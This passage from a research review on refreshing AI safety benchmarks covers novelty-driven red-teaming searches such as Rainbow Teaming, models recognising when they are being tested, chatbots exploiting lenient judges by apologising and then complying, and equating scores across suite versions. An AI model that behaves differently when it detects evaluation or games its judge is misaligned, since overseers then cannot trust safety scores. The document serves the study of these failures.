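Training on evolved problems helped more than training on the originals, but the independent problems stayed hard. The figures for trained models are probably a little high because they are the best results at any point in training. In Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, one round of training almost eliminated failures on the held-out prompts. This is partly because those prompts came from the same search as the training prompts. It may also be because a model can give the same refusal to many prompts, while each new programming problem may need a different algorithm. If so, safety suites will tend to saturate faster than coding suites.

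### Does the variety keep growing?

*BenchEvolver* asked six expert programmers which techniques the problems required. They identified 19 categories in the original problems and 30 in the evolved ones. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because they reviewed 207 evolved problems and only 72 originals. But about 96% of the lines of descent introduced at least one category that their starting problem lacked. The system mildly encourages this by recording which kinds of change have already worked and requiring a new problem that repeats one to be harder than usual to be accepted. The paper warns that the system may overfit to a few recurring failures if selection is too narrow over many rounds.

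Dai and colleagues, who evolve tasks alongside language models, used the Vendi score to track the variety of their tasks over a longer run. The score for the whole task archive kept rising, but by less each time they added tasks. They argue that this partly reflects the limits of embeddings, which can miss differences in meaning, and that the system was still producing plenty of new tasks. At generation 45 it added 71, of which 23 were harder versions of old tasks and 48 were new kinds. Their point about embeddings is fair, but the number of tasks that pass a novelty check doesn't show how different those tasks are from one another.

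Dai and colleagues also estimated how much changing the tasks helped. They measured the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a selected group of evolved models answered correctly. For groups of eight, the share was 67.9% when the tasks kept changing and 64.3% when they stayed fixed. For groups of three, the difference was only 0.1 points. The fixed-task figure is weak evidence because it comes from generation 5 of the same run, before the tasks first changed. Dai and colleagues assumed that progress would have stalled at about that point.

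In a more direct test of novelty's contribution, removing the filter that rejects tasks too similar to earlier ones lowered the share of questions answered from 69.0% to 68.6% for groups of eight models and from 60.8% to 60.3% for groups of three. In a separate test, dropping one of the four starting tasks changed the result by 1.4 points. The novelty filter therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice of starting tasks. This system creates new models by merging existing ones, without training them on the tasks, so the result is only indirectly relevant to a developer who trains on a suite.

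*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a fixed test can hold back training. An AI agent repeatedly chose training data to improve a model's score on one benchmark, and progress stalled when that score was its only guide. When progress stalled for a second version of the agent, it examined the failures in more detail, then moved to harder examples, then added related tasks. With a similar amount of data, the average score on eight benchmarks was 73.7 with the second version and 66.4 with the first. The original benchmark had stopped being a useful guide well before the model reached its limit. Each of the changes gave part of the gain on its own, so the added tasks explain only some of it.

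### Why new items can still be easy

As in Wiegand's experiment, a search can keep adding "novel" items that only fill the gaps between old ones. Suppose the only descriptor is how openly a prompt states a harmful purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the archive has five prompts spaced evenly from one end to the other, a new one can be at most 0.125 from its nearest neighbour. With 101 evenly spaced prompts, the limit is 0.005. The search will still rank the candidates and keep the most novel ones, but these will hardly differ from the prompts already in the archive.

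Once Rainbow Teaming has filled the 100 cells in its grid, it can replace prompts but can't add a new kind of prompt. Designers can add cells by adding a descriptor or dividing the categories more finely, but then the new variety comes from the designers rather than the search.

A new prompt can also be easy. A chatbot that has learned not to forge documents will decline to forge a gym membership letter, even if no earlier prompt mentioned one. Testers could require each new prompt to make some current model fail, but they would have to search through more candidates as models improve. If one candidate in ten causes a failure, the search needs about 500 candidates to find 50 usable prompts. If training reduces that rate to one in 1,000, the search needs about 50,000 and is close to disengagement.

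Novelty could make a suite saturate sooner. If varied prompts are better training data, a developer who trains on them will fix more weaknesses in each round and leave fewer for the next suite to expose. An objective-only search that finds one trick at a time might produce hard-looking suites for longer because each round of training fixes so little. How long a suite stays hard is therefore a poor measure of whether the method works.

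None of these studies compares refreshing a suite with novelty search to refreshing it with a search for failures alone over several rounds of safety training. A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model. In each round, one copy would train on prompts chosen because they are novel and cause failures, and the other on the same number of prompts chosen only because they cause failures. Researchers would then rerun the prompts from every earlier round on both copies to check for forgetting. They would also attack both copies with a third search that had supplied none of the training data, and test them on harmless prompts to catch blanket refusals.

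Suppose the novelty-selected suite saturated first. If the third search found fewer failures in the copy trained on that suite than in the other copy, the suite would have become easy because the model was safer. If the third search found equally many failures in both copies, the novelty search would have covered the variation its descriptors measure but missed weaknesses they don't capture.

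## Can the test generator or the judge become a new signature?

A developer can replace every prompt in a suite and leave most of the test unchanged. Often one language model writes all the new prompts, the prompts cover the same categories as the old ones, and the same judge grades the responses. A model that has learned to respond to any of these fixed parts will pass the refreshed suite for the same reason it passed the old one.

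Suppose the generator usually starts a prompt with the asker's job and ends it with a deadline. A chatbot trained on several rounds of these prompts might become careful whenever a request follows that pattern. It would then refuse to forge a gym membership letter, a topic new to the suite, if the request followed the pattern, but forge one for a user who asked in a single blunt line. A novelty score would not reveal the problem, because it measures differences between prompts, and a habit they all share doesn't raise the score.

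One round of training doesn't seem to be enough to turn the test generator into a signature. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model on one mutator's prompts, a new search with the same mutator, categories and judge still found many prompts that worked. So the model hadn't learned to refuse everything the mutator wrote, though further rounds might have taught it more of the mutator's style.

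### How much variety one model supplies

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models by giving each model the same open-ended requests ten times. The requests, such as one for a riddle, included 100 that the researchers wrote or picked and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers counted as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names counted as one. A classifier decided which answers were the same, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs.

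The usefulness score below combines the quality of the answers with their variety. Repeated answers earn nothing, and later answers count for less.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

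Small models often gave more varied answers than large ones from the same family, but variety can come with poor quality, as it did for Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 curated requests. Their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at one institution. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to the generator a tester chooses now.

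An evolutionary search probably gets more variety from a generator than drawing ten independent samples does. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's answers became more varied when they showed it its earlier answers and asked for something different, which is roughly how an archive could guide a generator. The trivia questions that Rainbow Teaming rewrote from stored ones were also less repetitive than those it wrote from scratch. But a generator can cover many topics and still write in the same style.

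### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It could undermine a refreshed suite more thoroughly than any one generator's style could, because a model that recognises tests in general doesn't need to have seen a particular suite before.

The most direct way to measure how much a transcript looks like a test is to ask models. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They had 12 models read transcripts and answer up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

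Each model's AUROC is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

The format of the transcripts may explain part of this. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were mostly coding sessions. A model that labeled every chat a test and everything else real would score about 0.60.

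Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, if the model answers honestly. The question itself may make a model suspicious, but this doesn't change the AUROC if it raises all scores equally. The wording also matters, since choosing the best questions for each model instead of one set for all raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. It is therefore hard to measure a trend from the 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall but used a fixed set of questions and different transcripts.

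Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on these activations, separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a probe can find a distinction that the model never uses, so this result alone doesn't show that the models behave differently in tests.

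A third method counts how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw this rate rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the model telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of its samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

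The lower figure could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a scenario's story, and warns that this reasoning may not stay legible in a model's output. Counts of such remarks are therefore a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test.

### What awareness does to a safety score

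Evaluation awareness invalidates a test only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. These experiments are better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a model's remarks about being tested, which might accompany good behaviour without causing it.

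According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed more evaluation awareness. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation in Astra's system card. Astra couldn't have memorised OpenAI's tests with blocked actions, but it may still have recognised them as tests.

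According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar performance by the two models on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is possible, but the scores would also be similar if awareness had risen without affecting behaviour.

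### Do tests look different from real use?

When three of the newest models in *EvalDetectBench* judged a selection of benchmarks, more than 83% of their answers on average pointed to a test. Their AUROCs were well above 0.5, so they weren't simply calling everything a test. But false alarms were common. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions and only two questions, about half of the answers wrongly pointed to a test.

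Some of the most recognisable tests were written by people, including MMMLU, a multilingual exam, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. When asked one question, Claude Opus 4.6 classed 95% to 100% of their transcripts as tests, though the figure fell to 60% on another question. Exam questions are recognisable whoever writes them, and the comparison is between benchmarks and real use, so it can't isolate the effect of a prompt being machine-written.

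The coding sessions show that a model's style can affect these judgements. Six models each read sessions in which one of the six had written the assistant's replies. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like, with scores about 0.155 lower than for the other models' sessions. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and Li and colleagues attribute most of this to style rather than differences in what users asked for.

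These models wrote replies rather than test prompts, and 11.25% leaves most of the variation unexplained. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a test generator's style could become a new signature, because the traces of a model's style were consistent enough that models from other companies reacted to them in the same way.

### Changing where the items come from

Drawing items from real use is the reply with the most direct evidence. OpenAI takes earlier conversations, with privacy protections, and has a new model continue them. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), this made models less likely to recognise the evaluation and helped OpenAI estimate risks before release.

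Such conversations still contain another model's replies. Li and colleagues removed between zero and nine messages from the end of real sessions and had the model under test write replacements. The identity of the original model explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in scores, with no steady decline as more messages were removed. Li and colleagues suggest using conversations from models in the same family as the one under test.

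Some harms also come up rarely in real conversations. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 in 2,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection, concerns self-harm. A tester who wanted 100 such items would have to search about 200,000 conversations. Real conversations may therefore be an easier source of realistic wording and settings than of a complete safety suite.

Human authors would probably bring more variety, judging by the small group in NoveltyBench. But people who write to one specification can also produce a house style, which is one reason MLCommons is opening AILuminate to a wider range of contributors. Models can also recognise tests written by humans, as MMMLU and Cybench show.

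Using several generators also lets the tester compare them. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 95% of the prompts from generator A, which the developer has used for years, but to only 70% of the prompts from generators B and C. If an older model scores about the same on all three sets, the chatbot has probably learned something specific to A. A tester who used only A would see the 95% and miss the difference.

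*BenchEvolver* partly tests this idea for programming. Training a model on one generator's problems also improved its success on another's, so some of what it learned was not specific to the first generator. Measuring how much was specific to that generator would also have required the model's score on new problems from it.

None of these changes helps if every author writes tests for the same list of categories. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only two were designed to find wholly unforeseen behaviour, and only 72 came with a statement of which risks they covered. One of the two used a language model to write its tests, so a machine generator given enough freedom can find things its users had not anticipated. The review doesn't measure whether adding categories to a suite makes it harder to overfit.

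### How a search exploits its judge

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary responses can still produce a suite full of them. Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts and the model fails on 10. The judge catches all 10 but also marks 2% of safe responses as unsafe. The search will then report about 210 failures, and 200 of them will be the judge's errors. If the model had failed on 1,000 prompts, only about 15% of the reported failures would be errors, so the problem gets worse as models become safer.

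Rerunning the prompts with the same judge will remove random errors but not consistent ones. Selecting for novelty won't remove consistent errors either, and may fill the archive with different ways to confuse the judge. A simple judge, such as Mitra's, which looked for refusal phrases, is easier to confuse.

The model under test can exploit a judge as well. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a program that gave the same reply to every question and won 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares chatbots' answers. AlpacaEval doesn't test safety, but a safety judge can also respond to style, as with the stock refusal phrases in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. If a developer rewards a chatbot for responses that such a judge accepts, the chatbot may learn to apologise but still write the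 sick note. New prompts would not expose this, because the same judge would mark the answers.

A developer can also gain from a judge's errors by submitting several versions of a model and reporting the best score. Messing simulated this with ratings of political ideology on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten submissions inflated the best score by 0.26 points on average. Using three judges cut the inflation by 30%, and adding five wordings of the judge's instructions brought the reduction to 46%.

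In the simulation, 73% of the exploitable variation comes from some judges being more lenient than others. That share seems too high for a suite that gives every submission to the same judge, since a lenient judge would raise all ten scores equally. The developer would gain only from errors that favour one version over another.

### How much judges disagree

Messing also measured disagreement in safety judgements. Three language models judged 141 items from AILuminate, each a prompt with a response, under five wordings of their instructions and three randomness settings. With eight repetitions of each combination, there were 50,760 judgements. Disagreement over particular items accounted for 43.9% of the variation in the verdicts, while instruction wording and the randomness setting each accounted for less than 5%.

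The 44% is a share of the variation in the judges' verdicts, not the share of items they disagreed about. The judges marked 94% of responses safe overall and were unanimous on most items, so there was little variation, and much of it came from a few borderline cases. The share also depends on the statistical model, and was 87% under one designed for yes-or-no outcomes.

A smaller check compared three sets of judges and found that using more capable judges did not make them agree. Item-level disagreement accounted for 60.6% of the variance among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 28.3% among three open-weight models, and 23.8% among the original three judges. MLCommons reports a range of 44% to 61%, depending on the tier of judge, but this combines the two experiments. Within the smaller check, which is the one that compared tiers, the range was 24% to 61%.

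A search that rewards "unsafe" verdicts from one judge will tend to collect these borderline cases. In Shirali and colleagues' theory, a benchmark built from failures can do the same.

### Adding judges and checking them

More items can average out a judge's quirks about individual responses. They can't remove a judge's preference for one model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point with a statistical model of benchmark scores. In simplified form, the error variance that matters when comparing models is:

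error variance = (model-by-item variance) / (number of items) + (model-by-judge variance) / (number of judges) + (remaining variance) / (number of items × number of judges)

The middle term measures how much judges differ in which models they favour, and refreshing the suite by adding or replacing items does not reduce it. Suppose its standard deviation is 2 percentage points. With one judge, two models must differ by 1.96 × √(2 × 2²), or about 5.5 points, before a tester can be confident that the difference is real, even if the suite has unlimited items. With four judges, the threshold falls to about 2.8 points.

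Several judges can still share a bias. Messing compared language-model judges with nine people on 50 responses about political institutions. Individual combinations of judge, instructions and randomness setting agreed with the human majority on 66% to 84% of responses, with a mean of 77.7%. Averaging over judges and settings raised agreement only slightly, to 80%, which was more accurate than 73% of the individual combinations but less accurate than the best. The disagreements were more useful, because the judges tended to be less accurate on items where their verdicts varied more (a correlation of −0.68). This supports MLCommons's plan to send such items to human reviewers.

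Testers need trusted verdicts from another source, usually people, to check whether a judge is right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that asking a judge the same thing repeatedly measures only its random variation. A judge that always wrongly accepts an apology followed by a forged note would look perfectly reliable. Rewording the judge's instructions can show whether its verdicts depend on the wording, but only trusted verdicts can show how often it errs and in which direction.

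The labelled responses should include some that the latest search found and some from the latest model, because a judge that did well on last year's responses may do badly on a style that training has since favoured. Testers should also keep some older responses and have the judge mark them again at each refresh. If its verdicts change, the judge has drifted, perhaps because its provider updated it.

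## How can a changing suite be scored and compared over time?

Most suites report a single score, the share of tests that a model passes. That score can stay the same when a model develops a serious fault, and it can fall after a refresh even if models have become safer. Testers who keep changing a suite therefore need more detailed scores and a measure of how hard the new tests are.

### How an average hides a fault

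Yadav took an airline's customer-service agent from an existing benchmark and damaged it in seven ways, one at a time. One version had no tool for cancelling reservations, for example, and another transferred every customer to a human. Yadav ran the agents on 50 hand-written tasks and on 90 scenarios that a language model had generated from the airline's policy, three for each of 30 requirements. A suite counted as detecting a fault if the pass rate fell by more than 0.10 and the drop was statistically significant. The generated suite detected one of the seven faults, and the hand-written suite detected none.

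Much of this result is simple arithmetic. A fault can lower the score only through the tests it affects, and only if the agent used to pass them. If a suite has N tests, and the agent passed b of the affected ones before the fault, then:

largest drop the fault can cause = b / N

Removing the cancellation tool affected 12 of the 90 generated scenarios. The undamaged agent had passed 8 of these, so the overall score could fall by at most 8/90, or about 0.09. That drop is below the threshold, even though the damaged agent failed all 8.

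| Removing the cancellation tool | Generated suite | Hand-written suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tests affected | 12 of 90 | 7 of 50 |
| Affected tests passed beforehand | 8 | 3 |
| Largest possible drop in the overall score | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Drop within the affected tests | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Change in the overall score | −0.08 | +0.04 |

On the hand-written suite, the agent without the tool passed 27 of 50 tasks, while the intact agent passed 25. The agent without the tool failed all three of the affected tasks that the intact agent passed, but it passed five more of the other 43. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and each task ran only once, so the five extra passes were probably luck.

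Luck also inflated the 0.43 drop. Yadav reran the seven affected tasks three times each. The damaged agent failed all 21 attempts and the intact agent passed only three, all on the same task, so the drop in the reruns was 0.14.

Yadav could trace which tests were affected for five of the airline faults. Four of these five could lower the score by at most 0.10 on either suite. Reducing the detection threshold to 0.05 would have left only one of the five with a largest possible drop too small to detect, but it would not have helped much. The scores were so noisy that the generated suite would have detected just one more fault, and the hand-written suite still none.

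Safety suites have the same limit. If 20 of 1,000 prompts ask for forged medical documents and a chatbot declines them all, a new version that forges every one will lose only two percentage points. Novelty search makes this worse because it fills a suite with many kinds of test and few of each kind.

Yadav recommends scoring each part of the suite separately, which exposes the missing tool at once. Separate scores also keep improvements from offsetting faults. Deleting the rule about cancellations within 24 hours made the agent pass about four more of the 13 tasks that involved it, because the agent had been applying the rule too strictly.

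But if each of 30 separate scores has a 5% chance of falling significantly by luck, there is about a 79% chance that at least one will. Testers should therefore rerun any group of tests whose score drops before concluding that the model has got worse.

Separate scores also can't show a fault that affects tests in several groups. The version that transferred every customer raised the share of hand-written airline conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84%, but few tests were labelled as transfer tests. In a second set of tests, for a retail agent, no hand-written task had that label, yet the overall score fell by 0.17. Yadav suggests also grouping tests by what the agent does in them, such as transferring a customer or calling a certain tool, but has not tried it.

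### Did variety help the suite detect faults?

Yadav also compared suites of equal size. A suite of 30 straightforward requests detected none of the seven airline faults. Yadav then drew 20 random samples of 30 scenarios from the full generated suite, which contained straightforward requests, edge cases, and awkward but harmless requests. Five of the 20 samples detected the agent that transferred everyone, and one detected one other fault.

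This is only weak evidence that variety helps. The mixed samples missed the transfer fault three times out of four and the other six faults almost every time. They also covered different requirements from the straightforward suite, so the kind of request may not explain the difference. On the retail agent, with 16 scenarios per suite, neither type of suite detected any faults.

Yadav tried only one example of each fault per agent, and used the same language model as the agent, the customer and the judge. All the runs cost about $7 in total, so repeating the experiment with more faults and several runs per scenario would be cheap.

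### When a harder refresh makes a safer model look worse

Suppose a tester replaces half of a 200-prompt suite. Last year's model responded safely to 88% of the old version, and this year's model responds safely to 77% of the new one. The new prompts may be harder, so the drop doesn't show that the new model is less safe. Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that even identical scores represent different levels of ability if the items differ.

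A tester who saw an 11-point drop after a refresh could easily accept it as real. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on the same trust benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the changes were downward.

Exam boards face the same problem when students sit different versions of a test. Kolen (1988), in *Linking and Equating I*, describes the usual solution, equating, which adjusts scores for the difficulty of the version each person took. Many testing programmes do this with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each item separately. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied to safety benchmarks, the chance of a safe response is:

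P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to respond safely, and d is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination, a, sets how quickly that chance rises as ability increases.

Testers connect two versions of a suite by keeping some prompts, called anchor items, in both. In the example, suppose that a is 1 for every prompt and that 100 of the original prompts stay as anchors.

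| Prompts | Difficulty | Last year's model (θ = 2.0) | This year's model (θ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 anchors | 0 | 88% | 92% |
| 100 retired prompts | 0 | 88% | not run |
| 100 new prompts | 2 | not run | 62% |
| Published score | | 88% | 77% |

The tester doesn't know this year's θ or the difficulty of the new prompts, but can work them out:

1. Last year's results put the difficulty of the anchors at 0.
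2. This year's model passes 92.4% of the anchors, so its ability is ln(0.924/0.076), or 2.5.
3. It passes 62.2% of the new prompts, so its ability exceeds their difficulty by ln(0.622/0.378), or 0.5. Their difficulty is therefore 2.
4. Last year's model, with an ability of 2.0, would be expected to pass 50% of the new prompts.

This year's model is therefore safer than last year's, even though its published score is 11 points lower. With only 100 anchors, though, the difference between 88% and 92% could be chance, so a real suite would need more anchors or repeated runs. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists this anchor design among the standard ones for exams, where the two groups of students differ in ability and share only the anchor items.

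### What if the model has overfitted the anchors?

The same results could also occur if the new prompts are no harder than the anchors but this year's model has overfit to the anchors. Equating would then count the effect of overfitting as extra difficulty in the new prompts and overstate the model's ability.

Training on the anchor prompts can also distort other models' scores. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012) simulated human exams in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* and found that cheating on one version raised the equated scores of everyone who took it. Similarly, if a few models had trained on the anchors, the new prompts would look harder than they are, and the other models would get too much credit for passing them.

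Running last year's model on the new prompts would show how hard they are. It should pass about 50% of them if their difficulty is really 2, and about 88% if they are as easy as the anchors. Exam boards can rarely bring back last year's students, but a tester can run an old model on any item, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models as the link between sets of items for this reason. This only works if the old model is still available, so some reference models should have weights that the tester can store. During the study behind *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), one provider restricted access to a model version the researchers were using.

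Another possible check is to look for models that fail easy items while passing hard ones, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. They instructed models to be extremely cautious, either throughout a test or only on some prompts. A statistic for unlikely patterns of results flagged at least 80% of the runs in which only some prompts were affected, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that had learned the anchors might produce a similar pattern by passing hard anchors and failing easy new prompts, but the study did not test for overfitting.

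### How many anchors and reference models does this take?

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, tested anchors on general benchmarks that grew one dataset at a time. They estimated the properties of the first dataset's items from reference models' results, chose some items as anchors, and kept those anchors' estimates fixed as they added datasets. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted a model's full score to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

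Averaging a model's results on 100 random questions worked nearly as well as the anchor method for ranking models. On datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the rankings from random questions had a correlation of 0.91 with the full results, compared with 0.94 for the anchor method. With 200 questions, the figures were 0.96 and 0.97. Anchors are therefore mainly useful for keeping scores comparable across versions.

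Anchors should cover the whole range of items. When Habba and colleagues picked the items with the highest discrimination, their predictions got much worse. High discrimination can also be partly luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked the 25 most discriminating items using half of their models and checked them on the other half. Without a statistical correction, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one safety benchmark and 38% on another. With the correction, they kept 68% and 76%.

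The number of reference models may be a bigger obstacle. Habba and colleagues needed about 100 models for the Open LLM Leaderboard datasets, where 25 gave unstable results, but 25 were enough for a collection of questions on school and professional subjects. A tester with five models could compare outcome patterns but couldn't calibrate items this way. Running 100 new prompts once on each of 100 models would take 10,000 responses, which is affordable if the suite changes once or twice a year.

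Very hard items also make scores harder to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on one scale, but warns that the scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones because few models do well on them yet. According to the guide *Linking and Equating II*, equating methods were meant for small differences between versions. A refresh that deliberately looks for prompts that models fail could easily produce larger ones.

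Testers also can't assume that a reworded anchor is still the same item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the difficulty of benchmark items carried over fairly well in translation, but their discrimination did not. Even difficulty shifted significantly for a third to half of the items. Rewording a prompt within one language may change these properties less, but testers would have to measure this.

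Ability estimates can separate models whose scores are all close to perfect. On a set of 1,000 prompts where most models scored above 95%, Spagliardi and colleagues found abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06. These differences deserve some caution because the scale magnifies small changes near a perfect score. Going from one unsafe response in 1,000 to two changes the log-odds of a safe response by about 0.7, while going from 43 to 44 changes them by only 0.02.

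### Why novel items are hard to equate

Equating assumes that the anchors and the new items measure the same ability. This assumption is already doubtful for safety benchmarks. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a single ability explained only 47% of the variation between models and fitted the results poorly. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful.

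A refresh that changed the balance between harmful and harmless prompts would favour a different kind of model. If the new version had more harmless prompts, a model that refuses readily would drop in the rankings without having changed. Testers can prevent this by equating scores on harmful and harmless prompts separately.

Novelty search that selects for new outcome patterns will favour prompts that rank models in an unfamiliar order, including some that generally safe models fail and less safe models pass. Item response theory treats those as bad items. Keeping them would make the scale harder to interpret, but removing them would undo the novelty selection.

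I think it's best to score novel items separately. Once a suite has enough items of one new kind, the tester can check whether they fit the existing scale or need their own. Until then, the overall score would come from the anchors and from new items that resemble the old ones, and the novel items would show where a model has unexpected weaknesses.

### Tests selected against one model

Suppose models A and B are equally safe, and a tester searches for prompts that make A fail and keeps 100 of them. In the Rainbow Teaming study, prompts were on average about half as successful against other models as against their original target. If the same is true here, A will fail nearly all 100 prompts while B fails about 50, and B will look much safer.

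Even if all of A's failures are real, the comparison with B is unfair because the tester searched only for A's weaknesses. Searching against both models would fix this, but a third model left out of the search would then have the same advantage over both. A fairer approach is to search against models that nobody intends to rank with the suite, such as older ones, though their weaknesses may no longer matter much.

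The same bias can create false progress over time. Suppose a model fails each prompt in a group 30% of the time, and a search keeps a prompt after one failure. If the developer releases an identical model under a new name, it will pass about 70% of the kept prompts and appear to have improved. Rerunning the original model on the kept prompts gives a fair baseline.

Education researchers use a statistical check for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing an item. *Equating Tests. Part 2* gives the example of mathematics tests on which girls did better on number questions and boys on spatial ones, although their average abilities were equal. If most of the anchors were spatial questions, equating could distort the result. Safety testers could run the same check on models with similar anchor scores, but someone would still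 have to decide whether an item is unfair to a model or has exposed a real weakness.

### How a test score relates to real use

A search for variety gives a strange request as much weight as a common one, so the resulting failure rate doesn't estimate how often a model fails in use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below is calculated from their data using their formula.

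| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The paper gives the equivalent of about 1,150 failures for violence and 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula and reverses their order.)

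The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are four points apart, but the estimated failures differ by a factor of six. These estimates assume that a model fails on real requests as often as on the benchmark's prompts. Real requests are probably easier to handle, since many touch on a sensitive subject without asking for anything harmful, so the true numbers are likely lower.

Risk depends on severity as well as frequency, so a single failure on self-harm could matter more than hundreds of mildly inappropriate stories. Yu and colleagues recommend taking severity into account, but only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels in a principled way.

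### How MLCommons plans to rotate AILuminate

AILuminate has one of the most detailed public plans for keeping a safety suite up to date. The first version has 24,000 prompts written by people, covering 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons runs the tests privately and holds sets of prompts in reserve. Under its new plan, it will:

- retire prompts according to their measured performance, for instance when nearly all models pass them or when they stop separating models
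- recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language after every change, and commission new prompts to fill the gaps
- send cases that the automatic judge finds difficult to human reviewers, and report how much of the suite people have checked
- record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why it is in the suite

MLCommons planned to build the first parts during 2026 and has not yet published the full technical framework, so there are no results to assess. The plan includes measures of redundancy and diversity but does not mention novelty search. Its rule for filling gaps is a little like searching a grid for empty cells, except that people choose the categories and write most of the prompts.

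MLCommons intends to base its measurements on item response theory, which quantifies the case for retiring easy prompts. The information a prompt gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination (how sharply the chance of passing changes with ability) and P is the chance that the model passes. If two prompts have equal discrimination, one that the model has a 50% chance of passing gives about 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of passing.

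Retiring easy prompts lowers the average score even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 prompts, and the tester retires 600 that every model passes. The model now passes 300 of the remaining 400, so its score falls from 90% to 75%. Without equating, every refresh of this kind would make models look less safe.

Removing prompts that every model passes also conflicts with Yadav's result, because only tests that a model currently passes can reveal a new fault. If every model declines to forge medical documents, the tester can't use those prompts to judge which model is safest. But if the tester removes them all, the suite can't detect a later version that starts forging sick notes. Retired prompts should therefore go into a separate set that the tester still runs on each new model but doesn't count in the ranking.

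MLCommons also makes agreements with AI companies so that their abuse filters don't block thousands of harmful-looking test prompts. But this means a company can tell which traffic comes from the test. The prompts also pass through the company's servers, so they stay private only if the company doesn't keep them.

### Other ways to refresh a suite

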